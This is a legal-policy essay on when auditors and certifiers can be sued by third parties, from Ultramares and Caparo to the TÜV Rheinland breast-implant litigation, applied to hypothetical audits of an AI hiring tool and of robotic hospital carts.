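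ORCAA's audit of HireVue examined one use, a ready-made assessment for candidates early in their careers. It did not cover the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance for which critics had attacked the company. Yet a reader could easily conclude that a well-known sceptic had cleared HireVue's products. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who read the report, disputed that conclusion in *Fast Company*. Anyone who wanted to check had to accept limits on how they could use the report before downloading it from HireVue.

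ORCAA may have done that narrow job well, and HireVue let outsiders see more than many companies do. The problem was how HireVue announced the report. In financial auditing, the auditor's opinion appears in full alongside the accounts, in largely standard wording, so a company that exaggerates it is easy to catch. No such rule bound HireVue, so it could choose what to emphasize to the public. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends mandatory disclosure of the key components of audit findings so that peers can review them, which would partly address this problem.

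In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper for the German Marshall Fund, Goodman and Trehu (2022) call this kind of problem "audit-washing", after "greenwashing". An inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, can give false assurance that a company complies with laws and norms, and so excuse the harms it was meant to reduce. They recommend that audit rules specify who conducts the audit, what it covers, why it is done and what standards it uses.

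The charge covers two faults: an audit too weak to support its own conclusion, and a sound audit that the client advertises as more than it was. Engler criticized HireVue for the second. Better auditors would fix the first fault but do almost nothing about the second. Neither fault requires a plan to deceive. A marketing department that shortens "we found no evidence of bias in this assessment for these groups" to "independently audited for bias" may believe it has only made the statement shorter.

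### Mistaken readers or shrinking duties

Accountants have tended to blame the gap on public ignorance. On this view, people want things that no auditor can supply, and the solution is to teach them what an audit can do. The 71 per cent of investors who wanted absolute assurance against fraud are good evidence for this, and so are the Dublin students, who misunderstood less after being taught.

Critics reply that the profession decides what counts as ignorance. Prem Sikka and colleagues argued in 1992 that the profession favoured educating the public because it wanted to narrow the gap on its own terms. Humphrey, Moizer and Turley (1992), in *The audit expectations gap*, traced British accountants' responses to the gap over 20 years and found that the same complaints kept returning. They distinguish a *defensive* response, which reassures the public about the duties auditors already accept,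 from a *constructive* one, which changes the duties. A Canadian accountants' commission had sided with the critics in 1988. It found the public largely ignorant of what auditors do, but thought most of the public's expectations were reasonable and achievable.

The history of auditors' duty to detect fraud also supports the critics. According to Quick, finding embezzlement was once the main purpose of an audit. The emphasis then moved to whether the accounts were fair, and under the new standards, people who still expected auditors to look for fraud were mistaken. The public's expectation changed less than the rules did, and after a series of scandals, regulators gradually restored much of the duty.

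Changing the rules isn't always enough, though. American standard-setters issued nine standards in 1988 to narrow the gap. When Specht and Sandlin later asked auditors about a newer standard on fraud, in *Auditor Perceptions Of SAS 99*, the auditors were generally sceptical that it would restore public confidence. No standard can fully meet the public's demand either, because some frauds will always succeed.

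For company accounts, each side is right about a large part of the gap, and the proportions differ between countries. For AI audits the critics have the stronger case, although there is hardly an AI audit profession yet to narrow its own duties. Instead, the developer and the audit firm narrow them privately in each contract, and the developer's marketing staff then decide how much to say about those limits. Telling the public to expect less would correct the belief that an audited model cannot do serious harm. It would be the wrong answer to the nurse, who expected someone to have checked how the tool treats illness, which could have been done cheaply. Porter asked the public which duties auditors should have, but nobody asked the nurse before the developer and its auditor settled on checking sex and race.

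## When someone who lost money can sue the auditor

Suppose the audit firm had miscalculated, reporting an impact ratio of 90 per cent for women when the true figure was 60 per cent. The hospital group bought the tool because of the report, turned away hundreds of women and paid $2 million to settle their claims. The developer has since gone bankrupt. The audit firm still has money, but the hospital group never hired it.

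The developer could have sued the audit firm for breach of contract. The hospital has no contract with the firm, so it would probably have to claim *negligent misrepresentation*. The hospital would have to show that the firm made a false statement, believing it without reasonable grounds, and that the hospital was entitled to rely on the statement, did rely on it, and lost money.

A claim can fail on any of these points. The nurse's would fail on reliance, because she never saw the report. If applicants who had been ill sued the hospital, the hospital's claim against the auditor would fail on falsity, because the auditor's statements about sex and race in the original example were true. An auditor who asserts less makes fewer statements that could turn out to be false.

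Most of the case law is about whether the reader was entitled to rely on the statement. Courts are more cautious about claims for lost money than about claims for bodily injury, because any number of people can read a report and each may risk any amount of money on it.

### New York's narrow rule

The classic statement of that worry is the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet for Fred Stern, a rubber importer, and supplied 32 numbered copies. The balance sheet showed a net worth of just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had written $706,843 of fictitious sales into the ledger. The 17 invoices behind that entry lacked shipping numbers and customers' order numbers, and a jury could have concluded that the auditors never looked at them.

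Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money in reliance on one copy of the balance sheet, and a jury awarded it $187,576. The appeal judges agreed that the evidence supported a finding of negligence but threw out the verdict. The auditors knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders, but they didn't know which lenders, how many there would be or how much they would lend. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the case with an earlier one about a firm that weighed a shipment of beans and sent the buyer a certificate. The weighers were liable to the buyer for their mistake because informing the buyer was the whole purpose of the job.

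Cardozo left auditors exposed to claims of fraud, which he defined broadly. Auditors who certify that they know something is true when they don't know it can be liable to outside readers, even if they believed it. An AI auditor who writes "we confirmed that customers use the version we tested" without checking would risk this liability.

In *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co* (1985), the same court turned its approach into a test. Under this test, accountants owe a duty of care to an outsider only if they knew the client would use the report for a particular purpose, knew that the outsider was meant to rely on it for that purpose, and did something that linked them to the outsider and showed they understood that reliance. The court applied the test to two cases. The lenders who sued Arthur Andersen lost because they had received its reports from the borrower and did not claim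 any direct dealings with the firm. European American Bank could proceed with its claim against another borrower's accountants because it said it had met them throughout the loan to discuss their figures and its reliance on them.

New York courts have applied the requirement of a link strictly. According to *Economic Harm*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, one lender lost in 1988 even though the accountants had sent it the accounts at the client's request. Another lost in 1992, in *Security Pacific Business Credit Inc v Peat Marwick Main and Co*, even though it had phoned the auditor to say it was relying on the audit. The judges objected that a phone call would then be enough for any lender to turn an auditor into a guarantor of its loans. A dissenting judge complained that the majority had set one of the most forbidding barriers to accountants' liability in the country. The court was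 still using the 1985 test in 2010, in *Sykes v RFD Third Ave. 1 Assoc., LLC*.

This rule gives auditors a reason to avoid the people who read their reports. An audit firm that met with the hospital to explain what the firm had and hadn't tested would do a lot to close the expectation gap, but it would also create the link the hospital needs to sue.

### Section 552 and the Osborne computer

Many other states, almost half of all states according to *Economic Harm*, follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The Restatement is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts can choose whether to adopt it.

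Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information is liable to a limited group of people he intends to guide with it, or knows his client intends to guide. He need not know their names, but their loss must come from the transaction he had in mind or one substantially like it. If a client says it wants an audit to get a $50,000 loan from some bank, the auditor owes a duty to whichever bank lends the money. If the auditor agrees to the work on the express understanding that only one particular bank will see the report, other banks cannot sue. A bank that was supposed to lend $50,000 but instead bought a $250,000 stake in the company cannot sue either.

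The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). Osborne Computer made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. Arthur Young gave its 1982 accounts a clean opinion, and the partner in charge delivered 100 printed copies. The accounts showed a profit of $69,000, but an expert for the investors later estimated a loss of more than $3 million and listed over 40 deficiencies in the audit. A senior auditor had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended writing to Osborne's board about its weak controls, but his superiors did not follow his advice. Osborne was bankrupt by September 1983.

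The jury rejected the investors' claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation against Arthur Young but awarded them about $4.3 million for negligence. The California Supreme Court reversed that award. It held that only the client can sue an auditor for general negligence. Outsiders suing over a careless audit have to show negligent misrepresentation and be among the people covered by section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts.

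The court gave three reasons, which don't all apply equally well to AI. One was that liability to every foreseeable reader would be out of proportion to the auditor's fault, since the client prepares the accounts, supplies the information and controls who sees the report. AI developers have at least as much control over what their auditors are given and who reads the results.

It also thought that investors and lenders could protect themselves by checking the figures, commissioning their own audit, bargaining for better terms, or asking the auditor to report to them directly. This part of the reasoning is much weaker for AI. A hospital could try some of these steps, and its lawyers would be wise to insist that the audit contract name it as an intended reader. But it can't commission a serious audit of a model unless the developer grants access, and job applicants have no bargaining power.

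The third reason was that wider liability might not improve audits, for which the court had arguments but little evidence.

Under section 552, publishing a report to everyone makes it harder for any one reader to sue the auditor. In a 1998 Massachusetts case reproduced in *Economic Harm*, Nycal bought about 35 per cent of a company for $34 million in cash and stock after reading KPMG's opinion in the company's annual report. The company later went bankrupt, and Nycal lost its claim because KPMG had not known that Nycal, or any limited group like it, would rely on the report for such a purchase. The judges added that auditors cannot escape liability by deliberately ignoring what they would otherwise have known, but knowing that anyone might read a report does not create a duty to its readers. METR's reviews are freely available online, which helps public scrutiny but makes it harder for a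 reader who loses money to sue.

Compulsory audits might change this. Section 552 also makes someone under a public duty to give information liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. Once Illinois requires audits in 2028, a customer might argue that it is among those protected. The auditor would probably reply that the duty falls on the developer, and a court would have to decide whom the legislature meant to protect.

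### New Jersey's wider rule and its retreat

New Jersey tried a rule much more generous to people who read audits. Harry and Barry Rosenblum sold their catalogue showrooms to Giant Stores in 1972 and took payment in Giant's shares. They said they had relied on audits by Touche Ross, the successor to the firm in *Ultramares*. Giant had recorded assets it did not own and left out large debts, and the shares became worthless.

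In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that auditors owe a duty of care to anyone they should reasonably foresee will receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. Manufacturers were already liable to strangers who bought their defective products, and the judges saw no good reason to treat auditors differently. They reasoned that auditors could buy insurance and pass the cost on to clients, and that the threat of lawsuits might make auditors more thorough. They also saw limits to this liability, since a reader would still have to prove reliance and loss, and auditors could in some circumstances state in their certificate who was entitled to rely on it.

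In *Bily*, the California judges counted only two other state high courts, in Wisconsin and Mississippi, that had joined New Jersey in endorsing a foreseeability rule. They also pointed out that an investor who gets a report from a stockbroker is just as foreseeable as one who gets it from the company, so New Jersey's boundary looked arbitrary. Accountants in New Jersey lobbied for a change, as the law firm Norris McLaughlin recounts in *Volunteers Only Win in Tennessee*, and a 1995 statute replaced the rule with one close to New York's.

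KPMG later used the statute to defeat a claim by Cast Art, a maker of figurines that had merged with a rival whose accounts KPMG had audited. The rival had been booking sales before it shipped the goods. Cast Art won a $38.1 million judgment at trial. An appeal court agreed that KPMG was liable but ordered a new trial on damages, because Cast Art had not adequately proved its losses. In *Cast Art Industries, LLC v. KPMG LLP* (2012), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered the whole claim dismissed, because KPMG had not known when it took on the work that Cast Art would rely on the audit, and had not agreed to this later; becoming aware of it during the work was not enough.

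The statute covers accountants and "professional accounting service". Many AI auditors are not accountants, and it is unclear whether a New Jersey court would give them the same protection or return to the rule in *Rosenblum*.

### The English rule

The English law on such claims began with a case about a bank reference. An advertising agency, Hedley Byrne, wanted to know whether its customer Easipower could pay, and Easipower's bank replied that the company was good for its ordinary business. Easipower went into liquidation and the agency lost £17,000. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided in 1963 and reported in 1964, the House of Lords accepted that someone can be liable for a careless statement without a contract if the relationship is close enough. The agency still lost the case because the bank had headed its letter "without responsibility".

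The Lords applied this to auditors in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. According to e-lawresources' summary, the audited accounts showed a pre-tax profit of £1.3 million, but Fidelity had actually lost over £400,000. The Lords required three things for a duty of care: the loss must be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be close enough, and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. Caparo's claim failed even though it already owned some shares. The Lords reasoned that a company's yearly audit exists to help shareholders supervise the directors together, not to help an individual shareholder decide whether to buy more shares.

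Liability can also depend on who asks for the information, as a later case shows. In 2010 the London Playboy Club wanted a bank reference for a gambler, Hassan Barakat, but had an associated company request it without mentioning the club. The bank carelessly vouched for him and he defaulted. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that the bank owed the club no duty of care, because it did not know the request was made for the club. A hospital could face the same problem if it has a consultant request an AI audit report without naming the hospital.

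### Five readers of one AI audit

These rules can give different answers about the same report. Suppose the audit contract for the hiring tool says that the developer will show the report to one named hospital group and to other hospitals considering a licence. The auditor goes through the results with the named hospital group. Later, without telling the auditor, the developer shows the report to an investor who puts in $10 million and to an insurer that covers the developer against lawsuits. The report has no disclaimer, and all of them believe its false 90 per cent figure and lose money.

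| Reader | New York | Section 552 | New Jersey, 1983–95 | English law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (the client) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Named hospital | Probably, because of the meeting | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Unnamed hospital | No | Probably | Yes | Perhaps, if the group is small and definite |
| Investor | No | No | Yes | No |
| Insurer | No | No | Yes | No |

A "yes" here means the auditor owes the reader a duty of care. The reader would still have to prove carelessness, reliance and loss, and a developer that gave the auditor bad data would have trouble blaming anyone else. The investor might also have trouble proving reliance. The California judges doubted that Osborne's investors, who were eager to buy into a fast-growing company, would all have decided not to invest if the audit had shown a loss.

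Under section 552, one sentence in the contract would let the investor and the insurer sue the auditor. The auditor would then know about the $10 million and could charge more, test more or turn down the work.

### What a disclaimer does

Auditors can also word their reports to protect themselves from claims by readers. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay* (2002), the bank's loan terms required the borrower to send it audited accounts, and the auditors knew this. A Scottish judge let the bank's claim against the auditors proceed, remarking that they could have disclaimed responsibility to the bank but had not. Within months, the English accountants' institute recommended that its members include such a disclaimer, and the usual British disclaimer dates from then.

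A disclaimer of this kind protected the auditors in *Barclays Bank v Grant Thornton* (2015). Barclays had lent to a hotel group and blamed the group's auditors for missing a fraud. English law generally requires such a disclaimer to be reasonable. The High Court found that this one was, because it was easy to see in a short report and Barclays was a sophisticated bank that could be expected to read and understand it. The court dismissed the claim without a full trial.

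An Australian court reached the opposite result in *ABN AMRO Bank v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014). Standard & Poor's had given its top rating, AAA, to a complicated financial product, and local councils that bought it lost most of their investment. The agency's documents warned readers not to rely on a rating as investment advice, but the court still held the agency liable. The agency had issued the rating to tell investors how likely they were to be repaid, and the councils could not have worked that out for themselves. The liability was also limited, since only buyers of that product could claim, and they could lose no more than they had put in.

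A hospital buying a hiring tool has lawyers, as Barclays did, but it probably can't test the tool any better than the councils could analyse the product. If the disclaimer is on the first page and the hospital's lawyers read it, the hospital will probably lose. It has a better chance if the developer passed on only the audit's conclusion, with the auditor's agreement. In the United States, a report that lists customers among its permitted users, as SOC 2 reports do, can help them sue because it is good evidence under section 552 that the auditor meant to guide them.

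The closest precedent for AI may be *Merrick Bank v. Savvis*, because it was about a technical certification rather than company accounts. Savvis had certified that CardSystems, which processed card payments, met Visa's security rules. Hackers then broke into CardSystems and exposed about 40 million card accounts. Merrick, a bank that had dealt with CardSystems, put its losses at about $16 million. In 2010 a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss the bank's negligence claims, but it did not decide whether Savvis had been careless.

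No court appears to have decided a similar claim against an AI auditor. The first plaintiff to bring one will find it hard to show what a careful auditor would have done. The expert in *Bily* could measure Arthur Young's work against the accounting profession's written standards. AI auditors have no such standards yet, though *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) proposes government-mandated audits that would follow set standards. Until those standards exist, each side will hire experts to say what the auditor should have done. This also hurts careful auditors, who cannot defend themselves by pointing to standards they followed.

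### Whether wider liability makes auditors more careful

The New Jersey judges expected the threat of lawsuits to produce better audits. The California judges replied with the legal economist Daniel Fischel's argument that this threat deters carelessness only to the extent that auditors are more likely to have to pay after a careless audit than after a careful one. If investors sue and win whenever a company collapses, an auditor gains very little by being careful.

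Suppose that under a narrow rule a careless auditor has a 45 per cent chance of having to pay $5 million, and a careful one has a 5 per cent chance. Being careful then saves the auditor 40 per cent of $5 million, or $2 million on average. Under a wide rule the chances might rise to 90 and 70 per cent, and being careful would save only $1 million. But a wide rule also lets more people sue. If the damages rise to $20 million as a result, being careful saves $4 million, twice as much as under the narrow rule. Fischel's argument therefore shows only that wider liability can weaken deterrence.

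A different danger is that, on the same figures, the careful auditor's expected bill rises from $250,000 to $14 million, which no firm would accept for a $500,000 fee.

American states differ in how easily outsiders can sue an auditor, so researchers can compare them. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, found that auditors were more likely to warn that a struggling client might not survive if the client was in a state where such suits were easier. This is reasonable evidence that auditors respond to liability, but weaker evidence that audits get better, because auditors who fear lawsuits can protect themselves by issuing more warnings, deserved or not.

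Making AI auditors easier to sue could make them more cautious without making them more accurate. This seems to have happened to credit rating agencies after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the financial crisis, made them easier to sue. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that the agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative to investors. An AI auditor could similarly add to every report caveats that readers would soon learn to skip.

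The rating agencies also had a simpler way to avoid liability, which was to withhold their consent to be named. Under American securities law, an expert who consents to being named in the offering documents for a new security is liable to buyers for false statements, unless the expert can prove a reasonable investigation. Rating agencies had long been exempt. After Dodd-Frank abolished the exemption in July 2010, the big agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings in these documents. But the rules for bonds backed by loans, such as car loans, required issuers to disclose any rating that the sale depended on. Issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent, and part of the market stopped. Within days the Securities and Exchange Commission told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out, and in November it extended that permission indefinitely. The agencies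 kept rating bonds, with almost no exposure to the new liability.

AI auditors could refuse in the same way. If a state requires developers to have an audit and makes auditors liable to everyone who reads it, every competent firm may refuse to sign. The state would then have to waive the audit requirement or reduce the liability.

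## When someone who was injured can sue the inspector or certifier

The rules that protect auditors from lawsuits by lenders and investors cover financial losses. Someone who is physically injured because an inspector was careless has a better chance in court, and often doesn't need to have had a contract with the inspector or known about the report. This matters for AI because many safety audits look for physical dangers, such as help with building weapons, and most of the people at risk will never see the results.

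These more generous rules would not help the nurse, since losing a job interview is not a physical injury. But suppose the hospital group also buys robotic carts to carry medicines. The developer has hired an audit firm, which reports that the carts reliably stop for people. One cart fails to recognise a visitor on crutches, knocks her down and breaks her hip.

### Why courts treat injuries differently

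In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), fifteen years before he protected accountants in *Ultramares*, Cardozo made it easier for injured people to sue companies they had no contract with in American courts. A man had bought a Buick from a dealer and was injured when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and installed it without inspecting it. Cardozo held that a company whose product would put "life and limb in peril" if carelessly made owes a duty of care to the people who will use it, even without a contract.

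The fear of unlimited claims carries less weight when the harm is physical, because a bad wheel can hurt only the people in or near the car. A pedestrian also can't bargain with the maker of a passing car, as a lender can with a borrower. And courts consider bodily injury more serious than financial loss. They usually count property damage as physical harm too, though English judges protect property less firmly than people.

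The argument about numbers is weaker for AI, because a single fault in a model with hundreds of millions of users could injure people in many places at once. The model's auditor could then face something like the indeterminate liability that Cardozo feared. The argument about bargaining still holds, because the visitor on crutches had no way to choose a safer cart or pay for a better audit.

### Section 324A

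Injured people who sue inspectors in the United States often rely on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the same summary of the law whose section 552 deals with lost money. They must show that the inspector undertook, for pay or for free, to provide a service to someone else, and should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third persons or their property. They must also show that the inspector did the work carelessly and that physical harm resulted. Finally, they need one of these:

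- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the inspector had taken over a duty that its client owed to the victim; or
- the harm happened because the client or the victim relied on the inspector's work.

In *Byers v. Finishing Systems, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit gave examples of each. A repairman increases the risk if he fixes a shop's light so badly that it falls on a customer. A manager who accepts responsibility for a building takes over the owner's duty to keep visitors safe. An elevator company that agreed to inspect a freight elevator owed a duty to a man later hurt while operating it, because people rely on inspections.

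*Byers* was about how far such a duty extends. Carlisle, a manufacturer, installed paint pumps at an army depot in Pennsylvania and gave the workers between half an hour and two hours of training. Two months later, static electricity ignited vapour from paint thinner, killing two workers and badly burning a third. The workers were wearing street clothes instead of the anti-static clothing that safety rules required, and there was no evidence that Carlisle's trainer had mentioned this requirement. The survivors and families argued that Carlisle knew more about the danger than the workers did. The judges replied that a duty is only as broad as the task the defendant took on, and Carlisle had agreed to teach people to operate pumps. By the same reasoning, an AI auditor who suspects that a model is dangerous in some way probably has no duty under section 324A to test for that danger unless it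 agreed to.

### Testing laboratories and a magazine's seal

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is an American organisation that tests products against its own safety standards and lets manufacturers use its mark. In January 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when a colleague's fire extinguisher exploded and injured him. According to its label, the extinguisher had passed a 500-pound pressure test and a UL inspection.

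In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware found no earlier decision on whether a testing company could be liable to a stranger. The judge reasoned that if UL had approved the design carelessly, it would be liable under section 324A because its carelessness would have increased the risk to Hempstead. The judge therefore let the case go to trial, where Hempstead would have to prove the carelessness.

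The judge compared the risk with what it would have been after a careful inspection, and by that measure every careless inspection increases it. Other American courts compare the risk with what it would have been without an inspection, so an inspector who overlooks a fault can argue that he left the danger as he found it. UL would have had trouble making that argument. The county's fire code let the local fire official approve any extinguisher that UL had listed, and without the listing this one might never have been in the building. An AI audit can increase the risk even by this stricter measure if it leads a hospital to buy a system that it would otherwise have refused.

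The duty can also continue after the inspection. In a 1994 Californian case, a plumbing association had certified a plastic pipe that tests later showed did not meet its standards. The pipe was still in the association's directory about a month after those tests, when a builder installed it in an apartment complex, where it decayed and damaged the property. The association took another seven months to remove the listing. The appeal judges held that the association had undertaken to remove bad pipe from its directory as well as to inspect pipe. An AI auditor that promises to withdraw its approval if the developer changes the system would be in a similar position.

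*Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), from the California Court of Appeal, discusses the pipe case but reaches the opposite result on different facts. Raymond Dekens had repaired small appliances for more than 35 years and had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, when he died. His family sued UL, which had certified appliances of the kind he repaired. The judges held that UL had tested the appliances for fire, electric shock and accidents such as cuts from sharp edges, and had never undertaken to test whether they could cause cancer. UL's website said its testing was for "public safety", but the judges did not think this widened UL's task, so in effect they settled the expectation gap in the auditor's favour. If the auditor in our example had tested only whether hackers could take control of the carts, the visitor would probably lose for the same reason, even if the developer's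 brochure called the carts "independently audited for safety".

A company that gives a product its seal of approval can be liable under a different rule. In 1966 a Californian woman bought shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, and slipped on her kitchen floor the same day. She claimed that the magazine's publisher, Hearst, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal let her sue for negligent misrepresentation, because Hearst had taken money for the use of its seal and used its reputation to help sell the shoes. The court did not decide whether the shoes were dangerous. The seal promised only a refund or a replacement, but the judges held that this did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury. They refused to make Hearst liable without fault, since it had at most claimed to test samples and could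 not be held responsible for one badly made pair.

The court relied on section 311 of the *Restatement*, which covers carelessly given false information that leads to physical harm. The section also protects people whom the speaker should expect to be in danger when someone else acts on the information. It may therefore suit the hospital visitor better than the reliance branch of section 324A, which counts only reliance by the auditor's client or by the victim. The hospital relied on the audit, but the auditor's client was the developer, and the visitor had never heard of the audit.

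California's Supreme Court applied that idea in 1997, when it let a schoolgirl who said a vice-principal had molested her sue his former employers. They had written glowing references, which she had never seen, that left out earlier complaints about him. If the hospital had stopped sending staff to walk beside the carts because the auditor reported that the carts reliably stop for people, the visitor could make a similar argument. She would need a false statement, though, so a narrow but accurate report would not support her claim.

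### A ship and an aircraft

English courts have reached opposite results in two cases about vehicles that an inspector had passed as safe. The cargo ship *Nicholas H* developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from its classification society, a body that certifies whether ships are fit to sail, first called for permanent repairs but then accepted temporary welding. The welds failed within days, and the ship sank with cargo worth about $6 million. The law capped the shipowner's liability at roughly $500,000, so the cargo's owners sued the society for the rest.

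In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), known as *The Nicholas H*, the House of Lords held by four to one that the classification society owed the cargo owners no duty of care, even if its surveyor had been careless. Applying the three requirements from *Caparo*, the Lords found that a duty would not have been fair, just and reasonable. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who bought insurance on that basis. A claim against the society would have bypassed the cap on the shipowner's liability and added another layer of insurance. The Lords also noted that classification societies are non-profit bodies that work for safety at sea, and feared that lawsuits would make them defensive.

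The Court of Appeal decided *Perrett v. Collins and Others* three years later, in 1998. A man had built an aircraft from a kit, with a propeller that did not match its gearbox. An inspector approved the construction, and the Popular Flying Association, an organisation of amateur aviators, issued the certificate the aircraft needed to fly legally. The aircraft crashed and injured a passenger. The judges held that both the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care. They treated the attempt to use *The Nicholas H* against an injured person as an attack on the basic principles of negligence law.

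The better distinction between the two cases is that the cargo owners had insurance and a contract that allocated the risk, while the passenger had neither. On that view, the hospital visitor resembles the passenger. If a cart smashed the hospital's own equipment, the hospital would look more like the cargo owners, because it could have insured the equipment and negotiated with the developer. The more obvious distinction, that one case was about cargo and the other about a person, also explains the results. But it has the odd consequence that if a sailor had drowned when the *Nicholas H* sank, his family could probably have sued over the same weld and the same surveyor's mistake. The Lords' concern for non-profit safety bodies doesn't separate the cases, since the flying association was also a non-profit safety body.

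*Perrett* doesn't make every careless tester liable for every injury. British geologists surveyed well water in Bangladesh without testing it for arsenic, and a villager who said the water had poisoned him sued their employer. The House of Lords rejected his claim in 2006 because the geologists had no control over the water supply and no duty to make it safe, whereas the flying association in *Perrett* could have kept the aircraft on the ground.

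### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The longest dispute about a certifier's duty to injured people began with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. EU law required a "notified body", an organisation designated by a member state for the purpose, to check PIP's procedures before PIP could put the CE mark on its implants and sell them. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. According to a judgment of the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also approved the design of PIP's silicone implants. These approvals covered the design and the system for manufacturing to it, but not the gel inside each implant.

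From October 2002, PIP filled implants with an industrial silicone that was not in the approved design. TÜV made 13 visits between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. French health inspectors found the unapproved gel during a two-day inspection in March 2010. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. Estimates of the number of women affected worldwide range from 300,000 to 400,000.

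PIP went into liquidation within weeks, and French courts later convicted its managers of fraud. PIP's insurance covered only €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, a French legal study. The women needed a defendant with enough money to compensate them, which TÜV had.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV there for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. The German judges asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the rules required of TÜV. According to the court's summary, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment* (2017), a notified body such as TÜV has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there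 is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left each country to decide when those people could claim damages.

Schmitt lost in June 2017 because the lower court had found no such warning signs in her case. German law sometimes lets outsiders sue under a contract that is partly meant to protect them. In a later case about the same implants, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020), Germany's highest civil court, held that patients could not sue this way under TÜV's contract with PIP. It treated breach of the medical-device rules, which exist to protect patients, as a separate ground for a claim.

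French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found that it was and ordered it to make interim payments of €3,000 each to 1,700 women until experts could assess their injuries, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. A court in Paris rejected another claim against TÜV, and in 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the Toulon decision. The Cour de cassation quashed the Aix judgment in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), which found TÜV and its French sister company liable for failures from September 2006 onwards. TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the Paris ruling contradicted both the EU judgment and a ruling by the Versailles appeal court four months earlier.

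In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV could be liable. It applied the same EU rule as the German judges but found plenty of warning signs. The purchase orders that TÜV's auditors had checked included too little approved gel for the number of implants PIP was making, and none in 2004. The auditors had also found serious, recurring sterilisation problems. In the court's view, TÜV's French company had played down these problems, recommended that PIP keep its certificate and grown steadily closer to PIP.

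TÜV had argued that comparing purchases with production was beyond a notified body's ordinary work. PIP bought several kinds of gel and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to pick out one gel, estimate how much of it production required and allow for existing stock. TÜV also denied that a surprise visit would necessarily have exposed the fraud. The Paris judges had been sure it would, because PIP's staff would have had no time to hide the drums of industrial gel.

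The Cour de cassation faulted the Paris judges for starting TÜV's liability as late as September 2006, given what the 2004 records showed. But in a companion case, the Cour de cassation (2023) held that an appeal court could not blame TÜV for CE marks from April 2001, because the fraud began in late 2002 and auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004.

Women could claim for anxiety even if their implants had not ruptured. Women outside the EU could also claim, because the CE mark had given them confidence too. In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal. The most recent rulings in the litigation described in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) are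 from January and June 2024. Both confirm that a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections that the facts called for.

Schmitt lost and the French women won in large part because the courts differed on what an auditor should notice in records already available to it. AI auditors could face the same question if, for example, a developer's bills show far more computing than its declared training runs could have used. A French judge might well expect the auditor to ask what the rest was for, even if the contract required only a check on the declared runs.

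### The visitor's claim against the carts' auditor

No court appears to have decided an injured person's claim against an AI auditor. Under the American rules, the visitor's claim would depend heavily on what the auditor agreed to do and what the hospital did with the report.

| What happened | Her likely chances against the auditor |
|---|---|
| The auditor carelessly tested whether the carts stop for people, and the hospital withdrew its escorts because of the report | Good, especially under section 311 |
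| The test was just as careless, but the hospital ignored the report and would have bought the carts anyway | Poor, unless the developer relied on the audit or the court compares the risk with that after a careful audit |
| The auditor agreed to test only for hacking | Very poor |
| The auditor tested carefully and missed a rare fault | Very poor, because there was no negligence |
| The developer changed the software later, and the auditor had no duty to keep checking | Poor |
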